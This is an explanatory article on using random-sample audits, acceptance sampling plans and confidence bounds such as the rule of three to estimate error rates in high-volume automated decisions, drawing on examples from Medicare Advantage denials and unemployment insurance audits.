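# Sampling audits for estimating error rates in high-volume automated decisions

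## What a sampling audit measures

A sampling audit estimates how many of a large set of decisions are wrong by having people review a random sample of them. Factories developed the method to inspect manufactured goods, and financial auditors and election officials later adapted it. It is now used for automated decisions too, because software that approves claims, sets benefits or flags fraud makes decisions much faster than people can review them.

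Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and a team can review 250 of them. In four days the team checks 1,000 decisions out of four million. If it picks the 1,000 properly, it can estimate the error rate, which is the share of decisions that are wrong by a stated standard. It will not find most of the mistakes, and it learns nothing about any particular one of the other 3,999,000 decisions.

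Medicare Advantage insurers make decisions at a comparable scale. These private companies run part of the US health program for older people, and they often require approval before treatment. They decided nearly 53 million requests for approval in 2024, about 145,000 a day, and refused 4.1 million in full or in part, according to *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*, a summary by the hospital association AHA of research by the health policy group KFF.

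### Streams, frames, units and errors

An automated system's decision stream is the continuing flow of decisions it makes. To sample from it, an auditor needs a list of decisions, called the sampling frame. The list may differ from the stream. GAO's *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), a manual from the audit office of the US Congress, calls this difference the sampling gap. For example, the gap in a telephone survey of all adults is the adults without a telephone.

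For *RSI-Prime* (2026), a paper on AI, reviewers checked 400 randomly chosen records from a corpus of decisions identified in source messages. They could judge whether each recorded decision was real and correctly labeled, but not how many decisions the corpus had missed, because missed decisions had no records to sample.

The sampling unit is the item that the auditor draws and reviews, and the choice of unit affects who ends up in the sample. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* describes a national audit of unemployment insurance in which the unit for paid claims is one week's payment. A worker who collects benefits for twenty weeks is therefore about twenty times as likely to be selected as a worker who collects them for one. These unequal chances don't bias an estimate about payments, but an estimate about claimants has to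 correct for them.

An auditor can truthfully report different error rates for the same decisions depending on what counts as an error, so the auditor has to state the standard used. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) gives an example from the same audit. In 2023, an estimated 97.45% of California's denials for insufficient past wages contained some kind of error, but only 25.58% were improper, meaning that the worker was entitled to benefits. In most of the other erroneous denials, the state had mishandled a check of the worker's more recent wages, but a correct check would also have led to a denial.

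### Why chance has to pick the cases

In a probability sample, every decision in the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The chances need not be equal.

The rule follows from arithmetic. Suppose E of N decisions are wrong and each decision has the same chance, n/N, of entering a sample of n. The sample will contain E × n/N wrong decisions on average, so multiplying the number found by N/n gives E on average. In the example above, the multiplier is 4,000. When cases reach the reviewers by some other route, nobody knows what chance each wrong decision had of being included, so the auditor has no multiplier to apply.

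One such method is judgment sampling, in which an experienced reviewer picks cases that look typical or suspicious. GAO accepts this when the aim is to show that a program is vulnerable to fraud, not to estimate how common the fraud is. A judgment sample may happen to be accurate, but the manual's objection to using one for a general estimate is that nobody can tell how close the result is to the truth.

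Complaints are another way to estimate error rates, but they often produce misleading figures. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the inspector general of the US health department, covers refusals of admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. If every reversal marks a wrong refusal, at least about 17% of all refusals were wrong. Nobody reviewed the 82% that were not appealed, so the true share could be as high as 99% if all of those were wrong too. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that the inspector general now plans to examine a sample of case files.

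The same problem affects the much-quoted "90% error rate" that families suing the insurer UnitedHealth allege in *Class Action Complaint* (2023) for nH Predict, a tool that predicts how long a patient will need care. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the figure to the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The complaint also says that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal, citing a study of a different insurance market. If so few appeal, the reversal rate is compatible with almost any error rate among all denials.

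HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) shows how far results from a random sample can differ from appeals data. From nearly 283,000 denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019, investigators randomly selected 250 refusals to authorize care and 250 refusals to pay for care already given. They discarded 70 that fell outside the study's scope. Coding experts reviewed the rest, and physicians judged medical necessity where needed. An estimated 13% of the refusals to authorize care and 18% of the refusals to pay involved requests that met the rules. By comparison, insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed in 2014–2016. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and an insurer may reverse a denial when new documents arrive, but the appeals figure would still have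 been a very poor guide to denials in general.

Selecting cases by the system's own flags, or by those of a second tool, produces a similar distortion by design. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewing the 5% of hiring decisions with the highest bias scores found 55% of all harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random selection of the same size. This is an excellent result for finding harmed candidates, but harm was eleven times as common in the flagged group as in all decisions (55 divided by 5). A reviewer who saw only flagged cases could not have known that factor.

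State agencies that run SNAP, the US food assistance program, face the same choice between correcting errors and measuring how often they occur. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compares ways of choosing cases for a second check before benefits go out, either by estimated risk or by specific errors that an AI tool flags. Choosing by risk is sensible there because the aim is to correct errors. To estimate its error rate, an agency also needs a random sample.

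### How precise the estimate is

Different random samples from the same frame give different answers. The standard error measures how far the estimates typically fall from the true rate. When every decision has the same chance of selection, the standard error of an estimated error rate p from a sample of n is approximately

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Each reviewed decision counts as 1 if wrong and 0 if right. If the error rate is p, each of these values has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n of them has variance p(1 − p)/n.

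Say that the team finds 20 errors in its 1,000 cases. The estimate is p = 0.02, or 2%. The standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, which gives a margin of 0.87 points and an interval from 1.1% to 2.9%. Over the four days, that means 80,000 wrong decisions as the best estimate, with a plausible range of about 45,000 to 115,000. (The approximation breaks down when the sample contains only a handful of errors or none, and that case needs other bounds.)

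The size of the stream, N, affects the margin of error only through the finite population correction, a factor of √((N − n)/(N − 1)) by which the auditor multiplies the standard error when the sample is a noticeable part of the frame. With 20 errors in 1,000 cases, the margin is 0.82 points for a frame of 10,000 decisions, 0.86 points for 100,000, and 0.87 points for both four million and 400 million.

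The finite population correction is small even when the sampling frame is fairly small. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) audited 1,000 of 19,405 documents that an automated pipeline had classified. At an error rate of 50%, where the margin of error is widest, the correction narrows it from 3.1 percentage points to 3.0.

A sample does not need to be a fixed percentage of the whole, and GAO calls the common belief that it does intuitive but incorrect. Five percent of 131,000 items is about 6,500, more than an auditor needs, while ten percent of 200 items is 20, usually too few. For its unemployment audit, the U.S. Department of Labor instead assigns 360 paid cases a year to each of the ten states with the smallest workloads and 480 to every other state, however large.

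Halving the margin of error takes four times as many reviews, because the margin shrinks with the square root of n. Our team would need sixteen days instead of four to reduce it from 0.87 to 0.43 percentage points. The standard error covers only random sampling variation, not gaps in the sampling frame or mistakes by reviewers.

### Estimating a rate, passing a batch, confirming a claim

Auditors use random samples to answer three different questions, and a sample that works well for one may be wasteful or inadequate for another.

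To find out how large the error rate is, an auditor needs an estimate with a margin of error. The auditor has to choose the width of that margin before the work starts, because it determines the sample size.

Acceptance sampling helps a manager decide whether to release a batch of decisions, such as last night's benefit calculations, which the agency can still hold back. The manager needs only a rule fixed in advance, such as "release the batch if the sample of 200 contains no more than three errors". Designers choose the sample size and error limit based on how often the rule would release a bad batch or hold back a good one. A sample too small to give a useful estimate of the error rate can be large enough for this decision.

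Some audits test whether an announced claim is true, such as that a certain candidate won or that no more than 5% of decisions are wrong. The test requires more evidence when the facts are close to the boundary between true and false. If the team had reviewed only 300 cases and found six errors, its interval would run from 0.4% to 3.6%, well below 5%. For a claim of no more than 2.5%, even the full 1,000 cases are too few, since the interval reaches 2.9%. At an observed rate of 2%, reducing the margin to half a point would take about 3,000 cases. Auditors often cannot know beforehand how many cases they will need, so designs for this purpose let them stop early or continue, with rules that keep repeated looks at the data from producing false confirmations.

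### What the error rate counts

An error rate by case gives every wrong decision the same weight, while an error rate by money measures the share of dollars in error, so one large error can change the second rate far more than the first. Suppose the 1,000 sampled decisions are payments worth $500,000 in total, with 19 errors of $40 each and one of $9,240. The error rate is 2% by either measure. If the sample had missed the large error, the rate would have been 1.9% by case and about 0.15% by money. One sample can serve for both estimates, as GAO notes, but the dollar estimate generally needs more cases because amounts vary more than yes-or-no answers do.

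Harm is harder to measure. In one denial that HHS OIG reviewed, an insurer refused a walker, estimated to cost $112, to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who could not walk safely with a cane. In another, an insurer wrongly refused to pay a nursing facility about $50. Each counts as one error, and both involve little money. An auditor who wants the risk of a fall to count for more than a late payment has to assign the weights openly, and people will disagree about them.

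A system can also err in two ways, by approving a case it should refuse or by refusing a case it should approve. A sampling frame that lists only approved cases contains no wrongful refusals. The table shows a made-up system that handles 10,000 claims, before and after its operator makes it stricter. The stricter system refuses 500 more claims, 45 correctly and 455 wrongly.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
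| Approved claims | 9,000 | 8,500 |
| Wrongly approved | 90 | 45 |
| Denied claims | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Wrongly denied | 300 | 755 |
| Error rate among approved claims | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Error rate among all claims | 3.9% | 8.0% |

An auditor who samples only approved claims would see the measured error rate halve while the true rate doubled. A larger sample would not help, because even an auditor who reviewed all 8,500 approved claims would find none of the 755 wrongful denials.

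An audit can measure improper denials by sampling denied claims separately. The U.S. Department of Labor has data on paid unemployment claims from 1988, but it began its regular audit of denied claims only in August 2001. Each state now samples 150 cases a year from each of three kinds of denial. O'Rourke reports that between 9% and 19% of denials were improper over the past ten years. The audit doesn't assign a dollar value to improper denials, so any total that measures errors in dollars still leaves them out.

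The inspector general's 2022 study had the opposite sampling frame, which included only denials. It found that 13% of the sampled denials were wrongful. Insurers denied about 5% of authorization requests in 2018, which suggests that roughly 0.65% of all requests were wrongly denied. The study gives no figure for requests that insurers approved but should have denied.

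## Acceptance sampling: passing or rejecting a batch

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed acceptance sampling in the 1920s to check telephone parts. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they asked how little inspection would protect a buyer from batches with more than an agreed share of defective pieces. They proposed inspecting a random sample from each batch and using the number of defects in it to decide what happens to the rest.

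Acceptance sampling spread during the Second World War because armies had to accept huge quantities of ammunition and could not test it all. As *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from a handbook by the US standards agency NIST, points out, testing every bullet would leave none to ship. *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, from the same handbook, describes how army tables, navy tables and research at Columbia University were combined in 1950 into a military standard, MIL-STD-105A. Civilian bodies adopted its 1963 version as the American standard ANSI Z1.4 in 1971 and, with minor changes, as the international standard ISO 2859 in 1974. The US Defense Department cancelled its own standard in 1995 and named ANSI Z1.4 as one of two replacements.

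### The plan and its curve

A single sampling plan consists of two numbers, written (n, c): the sample size and the largest number of errors with which the batch still passes. If a share p of the decisions in the batch are wrong, the probability that it passes is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, …, c

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and each term is the probability of finding exactly k errors. The formula is accurate enough when the sample is less than about a tenth of the batch. For smaller batches, auditors use the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for reviewing each case at most once.

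A plan's operating characteristic curve plots P(pass) against p. Ideally, the curve would stay at 100% up to the highest tolerable error rate and then drop straight to zero, but only a review of every case achieves that. In practice the curve slopes down, and the plan's designer chooses where it falls and how steeply.

Suppose an agency considers a batch with 0.1% errors good and a batch with 1% errors bad, and wants a bad batch to pass only about 5% of the time. If it allows no errors in the sample, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. A sample of 300 is enough, since 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049. But 0.999³⁰⁰ is 0.741, so the agency would reject 26% of its good batches.

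Taking a larger sample and allowing a few errors separates good batches from bad ones much better. With n = 630 and c = 2, a bad batch has a 0.049 chance of passing, which is the sum of the chances of finding zero (0.002), one (0.011) and two (0.036) errors. For a good batch, these chances are 0.532, 0.336 and 0.106, so it passes with probability 0.974.

| Errors in the batch | Chance of passing, n = 300, c = 0 | Chance of passing, n = 630, c = 2 |
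|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 86% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

The chance of rejecting a good batch is the producer's risk, and the chance of passing a bad one is the consumer's risk. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives 5% as the usual producer's risk and 10% as the usual consumer's risk. The error rate that counts as bad is the lot tolerance ("lot" is the factory word for a batch). In both plans above, the lot tolerance is 1% and the consumer's risk is 5%.

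The corresponding figure for good batches is the acceptable quality limit, or AQL. ASTM (2018), an American standards organization, defines it as the worst tolerable average error rate over a continuing series of batches. Designers choose a plan so that batches at this rate usually pass. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, warns that most people mistake the AQL for the highest error rate that an accepted batch can have. He describes it as the worst quality that passes 95% of the time. By his definition, the AQL is 0.13% for the 630-case plan and 0.017% for the 300-case plan, but a batch with 0.5% errors still has a fair chance of passing either.

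### Reviewing the rejected batches

In Dodge and Romig's procedure, inspectors examine every remaining piece in a rejected batch and correct or replace the defective ones. This is called rectifying inspection. Under it, a larger sample can reduce the total amount of inspection, because fewer good batches are rejected by mistake and then inspected in full.

Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, worked through an example with batches of 1,000 pieces, a lot tolerance of 3%, a consumer's risk of 10% and a usual defect rate of 0.45%. With a sample of 75 and no defects allowed, 28.7% of ordinary batches fail, and inspectors examine an average of 340 pieces per batch. With a sample of 170 and two defects allowed, only 4.2% fail and the average falls to 205. Even larger samples raise the average again because they add more inspection than they save.

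The effect is stronger for the agency above if its batches contain 10,000 decisions. At the system's good error rate of 0.1%, the 300-case plan requires about 2,815 reviews per batch on average, while the 630-case plan requires about 875.

Rectifying inspection also limits the average error rate after inspection. For a batch of N decisions, the average outgoing error rate is approximately

AOQ = p × P(pass) × (N − n)/N

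because errors survive only in the unreviewed part of batches that pass. Under the 630-case plan, batches that arrive with 0.1% errors leave with 0.09% on average. Those that arrive with 0.36% leave with 0.20%, and those that arrive with 1% leave with only 0.05%, since nearly all of them get a full review. The peak of this curve, 0.20%, is the average outgoing quality limit. Whatever error rate the system produces, the long-run average after inspection cannot exceed it.

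The limit doesn't apply to any single batch. If a batch with 1% errors happens to pass, nearly all of those errors remain in it. Dodge and Romig also assumed that inspectors never overlook a defect and that someone corrects every defect they find.

### Why a pass is not an estimate

Dodge and Romig wrote that their procedure uses the number of defects in a sample only to choose what to do with the batch, not to estimate its quality. A pass means that the count was no higher than c, which can happen at many error rates. The 630-case plan passes 97% of batches with 0.1% errors and 39% of those with 0.5%, so a manager who knows only that a batch passed cannot tell which rate it has. An auditor can separately calculate an estimate or an upper bound for the error rate from the same random sample, but with zero to two errors the range of plausible rates is wide.

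A consumer's risk of 5% means that 5% of bad batches pass. This is easy to confuse with the percentage of passing batches that are bad, which depends on how many bad batches the system produces. Under the 630-case plan, if half of all batches are bad, with 1% errors, and the other half have 0.1%, about 5% of those that pass are bad. If nine in ten batches are bad, the figure is 31%, and if all of them are bad, it is 100%.

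Dodge and Romig knew that a buyer would rather have a guarantee about delivered batches. They declined to offer one because it would depend on how often the producer submits bad batches, and nobody could promise that this rate would stay the same.

### How much reviewing it saves

In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024), Klie, Haladjian and colleagues measured how many fewer reviews acceptance sampling needs than estimation. They studied data annotation, in which people label examples for training AI systems and experts check some of the labels. This resembles an audit of automated decisions because each label is right or wrong and checking all of them costs too much.

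The researchers calculated the average number of checks needed for batches of 1,000 labels under two sets of requirements. Under the strict set, a plan had to distinguish batches with 1% errors from batches with 3%, with a 1% chance of rejecting a good batch and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one. Under the relaxed set, it had to distinguish 2% from 5%, with risks of 5% and 20%. They compared these acceptance plans to estimating the error rate with a confidence interval, using a margin of one percentage point for the strict set and two for the relaxed set.

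Acceptance sampling with a sequential plan cut the number of checks by up to about 50%. In this plan, an expert checks one label at a time and stops once the result is clear enough or the total reaches a cap. Plans with a single fixed sample cut the number by less, and sometimes not at all.

The team also simulated 1,000 audits of each of two public datasets with known error rates. In CoNLL 2003, errors affected 6.4% of sentences, far above either limit. Under the strict requirements, the capped sequential plan needed 92 checks on average, compared with 803 for the smaller of two confidence-interval samples. In IMDB, a set of movie reviews, the error rate was 2.0%. Under the strict requirements this lies between "good" and "bad", so the verdicts were inconclusive, and the sequential plan needed 462 checks. Under the relaxed requirements, the sequential plan needed 155 checks, the smaller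 confidence-interval sample 260, and a single fixed sample 305.

The saving therefore depends on stopping early and on an error rate that is clearly good or clearly bad. It also depends on the margins chosen for the comparison, since a wider confidence interval would have needed fewer checks. The results come from calculations and simulations, and Klie and colleagues recommend testing the method in real annotation projects. They also misstate the guarantee when they describe β, the consumer's risk, as the chance that an accepted batch has an error rate below the acceptable level.

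### From parts to decisions

The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last version of the military standard, lists data, records and administrative procedures among the things its plans can cover. But the method depends on several conditions that are easier to meet in a factory than in a benefits office.

One is that the decisions form batches. The military standard calls for units of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. Last night's benefit calculations meet this description if the same software handled all of them. A system that answers requests around the clock has no natural batches, but an operator can divide its decisions by time, as Dodge and Romig did when they treated an hour's or a day's output from a conveyor line as a lot. (Separate plans exist for continuous production.)

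A software update should also mark the end of a batch. Suppose that 9,000 of a day's 10,000 decisions came from an old version with a 0.1% error rate and 1,000 came from a new version with a 5% error rate. The day's combined error rate is 0.59%, and the combined batch would pass the 630-case plan more than a quarter of the time. The new version's decisions would almost certainly fail if the manager tested them as a separate batch.

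A second condition is that someone can still act on a rejected batch. An agency can hold benefit payments overnight, but a bank blocks a card payment as suspected fraud while the customer is at the till. Reversing a decision later corrects only some errors. An insurer can pay a wrongly refused bill months late, but a patient who was refused a nursing facility bed has already gone without it.

Full review of a rejected batch is often impossible too. A team that reviews 250 cases a day would need 40 days for a batch of 10,000. The agency might instead repair the software and run the batch again, which could correct most of the errors. But it could not rely on the average outgoing quality limit, which applies only when people check every case in a rejected batch.

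Delay also changes who bears the two risks. In a factory, the producer bears the loss when a good batch fails. When an agency holds back a good batch of benefit payments, the claimants wait for their money, and under the 300-case plan this would happen to about one good batch in four. NIST describes a producer and a consumer who agree on the AQL beforehand, but claimants usually have no part in such an agreement, and the agency sets both risks for them.

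The third condition is that errors within a batch are exchangeable, meaning that a case's position in the batch doesn't help predict whether it is wrong. Software errors often break this condition, because one faulty rule can affect every self-employed applicant or every claim from one county. The pass probabilities still hold despite this clustering if the auditor draws individual cases at random from the whole batch, because every set of n cases is then equally likely to be drawn. Clustering does matter if reviewers take the first 300 cases of the night, or if they draw households and review every decision about each one. Klie and colleagues similarly recommend sampling whole sentences when checking text and counting each as right or wrong, because errors within a sentence tend to occur together.

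Even with a proper random draw, acceptance sampling limits the error rate of the whole batch, not of each group within it. If a fault makes the system wrongly refuse all 50 members of a small group in a batch of 10,000, and every other decision is correct, the error rate is 0.5% and the batch passes the 630-case plan 39% of the time. If the fault affects only ten people, the batch passes 97% of the time.

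A limit on the number of errors, like an error rate by case, gives every error the same weight. Dodge and Romig allowed inspectors to combine different defects only if they were about equally serious. They also warned that sampling might not suit characteristics vital to the product if inspectors could check them on every piece.

### Deming's objection

W. Edwards Deming, a statistician known for his work with Japanese manufacturers, thought that companies relied too much on inspection. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), he called acceptance sampling an important method but wrote that it "does not build quality that is not already there". In his experience, about 85% of problems came from the production system, which only management could change. According to Baudin, Deming's 1986 book *Out of the Crisis* was harsher, calling acceptance sampling a waste of money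 that guaranteed some customers would receive defective products.

Suppose a stable system gets each decision wrong with probability 0.5%, independently of the others. Under the 630-case plan, 39% of its batches pass and 61% fail, but the unreviewed decisions in both groups have the same expected error rate, 0.5%. Whether a batch passes depends only on chance, so holding back the failed batches without reviewing them does not improve quality.

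Deming proposed a different rule for a stable process, based on the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of letting one defective item through. Inspectors check nothing if the share of defective items is below this ratio and everything if it is above. With reviews at $10 each and an average loss of $500 per wrong decision, the threshold would be 2%. Baudin notes that the second cost is hard to estimate. The rule also assumes that someone is already monitoring the process for changes, for example with control charts.

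Dodge and Romig conceded much of this in 1929. They wrote that a factory could often do without inspection if quality varied no more than chance would produce. But people and machines fail from time to time, and quality then drops gradually or suddenly. Acceptance sampling is good at catching sudden drops. If a system normally has an error rate of 0.1% and a faulty update raises it to 2%, the 630-case plan passes 97% of normal batches and about 3 in 10,000 faulty ones.

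They also argued that rejections give producers a reason to improve. Full inspection of failed batches is expensive, and in Dodge and Romig's experience the expense led factories to find and remove the causes of defects. The military standard added pressure through switching rules. Two rejections within five consecutive batches trigger stricter inspection, and if five batches then fail under it, acceptance stops until the supplier has taken corrective action.

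This defense is weaker when defects are extremely rare. Baudin considers a new batch of 1,000 parts from a supplier with three defective parts in its last million. Without inspection, the batch has a 99.6% chance of having no defects, and a clean sample of 260 raises this only to 99.7%. The military standard likewise excludes AQLs below 0.01%.

Both sides are partly right about automated decisions. A stable program that mishandles a certain kind of claim will keep doing so no matter how many batches the agency rejects, and one correction to the code may prevent thousands of errors. But programs also change abruptly, when a developer releases an update or a data supplier alters a file format. Acceptance sampling is most useful just after such changes, while the agency can still hold the decisions back, as long as the agency also looks for the cause of any rejection.

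## Confidence bounds when few or no errors are found

A batch passes the 300-case plan only if the reviewers find no errors in the sample. The usual margin of error is useless for judging how many errors a passing batch could still contain. With no errors in 300 cases, the estimated error rate is 0, so the standard error is √(0 × 1 / 300) = 0 and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%.

That interval implies certainty that the system makes no mistakes, yet the plan passes 22% of batches with a 0.5% error rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found the same fault in evaluations of AI models. On a 20-question test of how well language models use software tools, some textbook intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

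### The rule of three

A better method is to ask which error rates would make a clean sample unlikely. As in the 300-case plan, a clean sample of n has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound, a figure that is at least the true error rate in 95% or more of repeated samples, is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

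p ≈ 3/n

When a sample of n reviews contains no errors, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate at about 3/n. For 300 clean reviews it gives 1%, and the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/300), is 0.99%. In a stream of a million decisions a day, a clean sample of 300 is therefore compatible with up to about 10,000 wrong decisions a day.

Doctors use the rule too. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever a reported complication rate is zero.

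An auditor can also use the formula to choose a sample size. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, says that bounding a rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1% takes 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials, respectively. Bounding it below one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

These figures assume independent trials. Lonkar (2026) warns in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that pages from one bank statement, or invoices based on one supplier's template, may not be independent. If reviewers check ten entries on each of 30 randomly chosen invoices, they have 30 independent observations, not 300.

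### When the sample contains a few errors

The Clopper–Pearson bound, often called the exact bound, extends the same reasoning to a sample with x errors. It is the error rate at which a batch would have a 5% chance of passing an acceptance plan with sample size n and error limit x. This equals the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, which spreadsheets can calculate directly. For a given x, when n is large and p is small, the bound is close to a constant divided by n.

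| Errors found | Approximate 95% upper bound | Exact bound for n = 300 | Wrong decisions a day, in a stream of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 1.57% | 15,700 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 2.08% | 20,800 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 2.56% | 25,600 |

Finding a single error raises the bound by more than half. An auditor who wants a bound of 1% and plans for one error needs 473 reviews instead of 299. Starting with 299 and adding 174 more only if an error turns up is not equivalent to planning for 473 from the start, because repeated looks at accumulating data require methods that account for them.

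These bounds are one-sided, so the entire 5% risk is that the true error rate is above the bound. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% risk at each end, and its upper limit for a sample with no errors is about 3.69/n, or 1.22% for 300 reviews.

For a finite batch, such as last night's 1,000 benefit calculations, the hypergeometric distribution gives a slightly lower bound. If M of N decisions are wrong, the probability that a sample of n contains at most x of them is

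Σ C(M, k) C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n), summed over k = 0, 1, …, x

The upper bound is the largest M for which this probability is still above 5%. Suppose the team reviews 300 of the 1,000 calculations and finds no errors. The chance of that is 5.7% if the batch contains eight errors and 4.0% if it contains nine, so the bound is eight errors, or 0.8%. With the same sample size and a batch of 10,000, the bound is 97 errors, or 0.97%, which is close to the ordinary exact bound. *Admissible Exact Intervals for One-Dimensional Discrete Distributions* (Yu, Wang and Zhang, 2024) provides free software for exact hypergeometric intervals.

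### Exact, Wilson and Jeffreys bounds

Many statisticians prefer one of two alternatives to the exact bound. The Wilson method calculates the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed rate, so the upper bound stays above zero even when the sample has no errors. In that case, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 2.71/(n + 2.71). The Jeffreys method is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a previously chosen probability distribution for the error rate. Its upper bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½.

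The table compares one-sided 95% upper bounds for a sample of 300.

| Errors found | Textbook | Jeffreys | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.64% | 0.89% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.88% | 1.30% | 1.48% | 1.57% |
| 2 | 1.44% | 1.83% | 1.99% | 2.08% |
| 3 | 1.94% | 2.33% | 2.48% | 2.56% |

Statisticians judge such methods by their coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the coverage of the textbook interval is erratic even in large samples. With a true rate of 0.5%, a nominal 95% interval has 94.5% coverage for a sample of 591 but only 79.2% for a sample of 592. Coverage drops because the interval for a sample of n cases with one error ends at about 2.96/n, which falls just below 0.5% when n reaches 592. The interval then misses the true rate in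 every sample with exactly one error, about 15% of all samples.

The Wilson and exact intervals have much better coverage than the textbook interval. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) simulated samples in which five rare events were expected and found coverage of 87% for the textbook interval, 96% for Wilson and 98% for the exact interval.

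Brown and colleagues recommended Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, they found both comparable to the Agresti–Coull interval, a relative of Wilson that they preferred for its simplicity. They called the exact interval "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above 95%. This extra caution means auditors must review more cases. According to *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021), estimating an error rate of about 1% to within 0.4 percentage points takes about 3,300 cases with the exact interval and 2,500 with Wilson.

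Several statisticians defended exact methods in comments published with the 2001 paper. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that coverage above the stated level is better than coverage below it. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". All three recommended newer exact intervals that are shorter than Clopper–Pearson intervals.

An auditor who reports only an upper bound has a further reason to prefer the exact method. Liu and Kott (2009), in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, note that a good two-sided method may work badly for one-sided bounds, because coverage errors at the two ends of the interval can offset each other. In their calculations for samples of 30, the exact bound's coverage never fell below 95%, while the Jeffreys bound's coverage fell far below that at some rates near the extremes.

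The same problem affects the audit of 300 decisions. If the true error rate is 0.7%, about 12% of samples will contain no errors, and each will give a Jeffreys bound of 0.64%, which is below the true rate. To correct this, Brown and colleagues, who are critics of the exact method, suggested replacing the Jeffreys limit with the exact one when an audit finds no errors.

### What a prior does when there are no errors

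A Bayesian chooses a distribution for the error rate, called a prior, before seeing the data. Reasonable priors lead to similar results when the sample contains plenty of errors, but the choice can determine the answer when it contains none. For 300 clean reviews, a uniform prior, which treats all error rates as equally likely, gives a bound of 0.99%. The Jeffreys prior gives 0.64% because it concentrates probability near 0% and 100%, and the clean sample rules out the upper end.

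Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, so the researchers tried a prior with that average and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. This lowered the bound to 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

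They favor such informative priors partly because the uniform and Jeffreys priors both give a 50% chance that the rate is above one-half, which few people would believe about a contrast agent. This argument is good when an organization has relevant experience and is making its own decision, but weaker when an auditor has to convince outsiders. An auditor who bases a prior on the old version of a program assumes that the new version is similar, which may be what the audit is supposed to check.

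### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes how often, over many samples, the method gives an upper bound at or above the true error rate. It does not mean that this system has a 95% chance of an error rate below 0.99%. Calculating that chance requires a prior, or knowledge of how common different error rates are among similar systems, just as the share of passing batches that are bad depends on how many were bad to begin with.

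A clean sample is also weak evidence of where the true rate lies below the bound. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, analyzes AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that test whether an AI model will produce harmful output. If none of the 520 responses were harmful and the trials were independent, the upper bound would be 0.57%. But that result is 77% as likely at a true rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it does little to show whether a developer has halved the rate from 0.1%.

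An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism. If ten equally large offices each find no errors in 300 reviews, combining their separate upper bounds gives an overall bound of 1%, whereas pooling the 3,000 reviews gives a bound of 0.1%.

### Checking many subgroups

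A low overall bound may hide a problem in a small group. If the 300 clean reviews come equally from 20 counties, each county has only 15, and its own upper bound is 18%.

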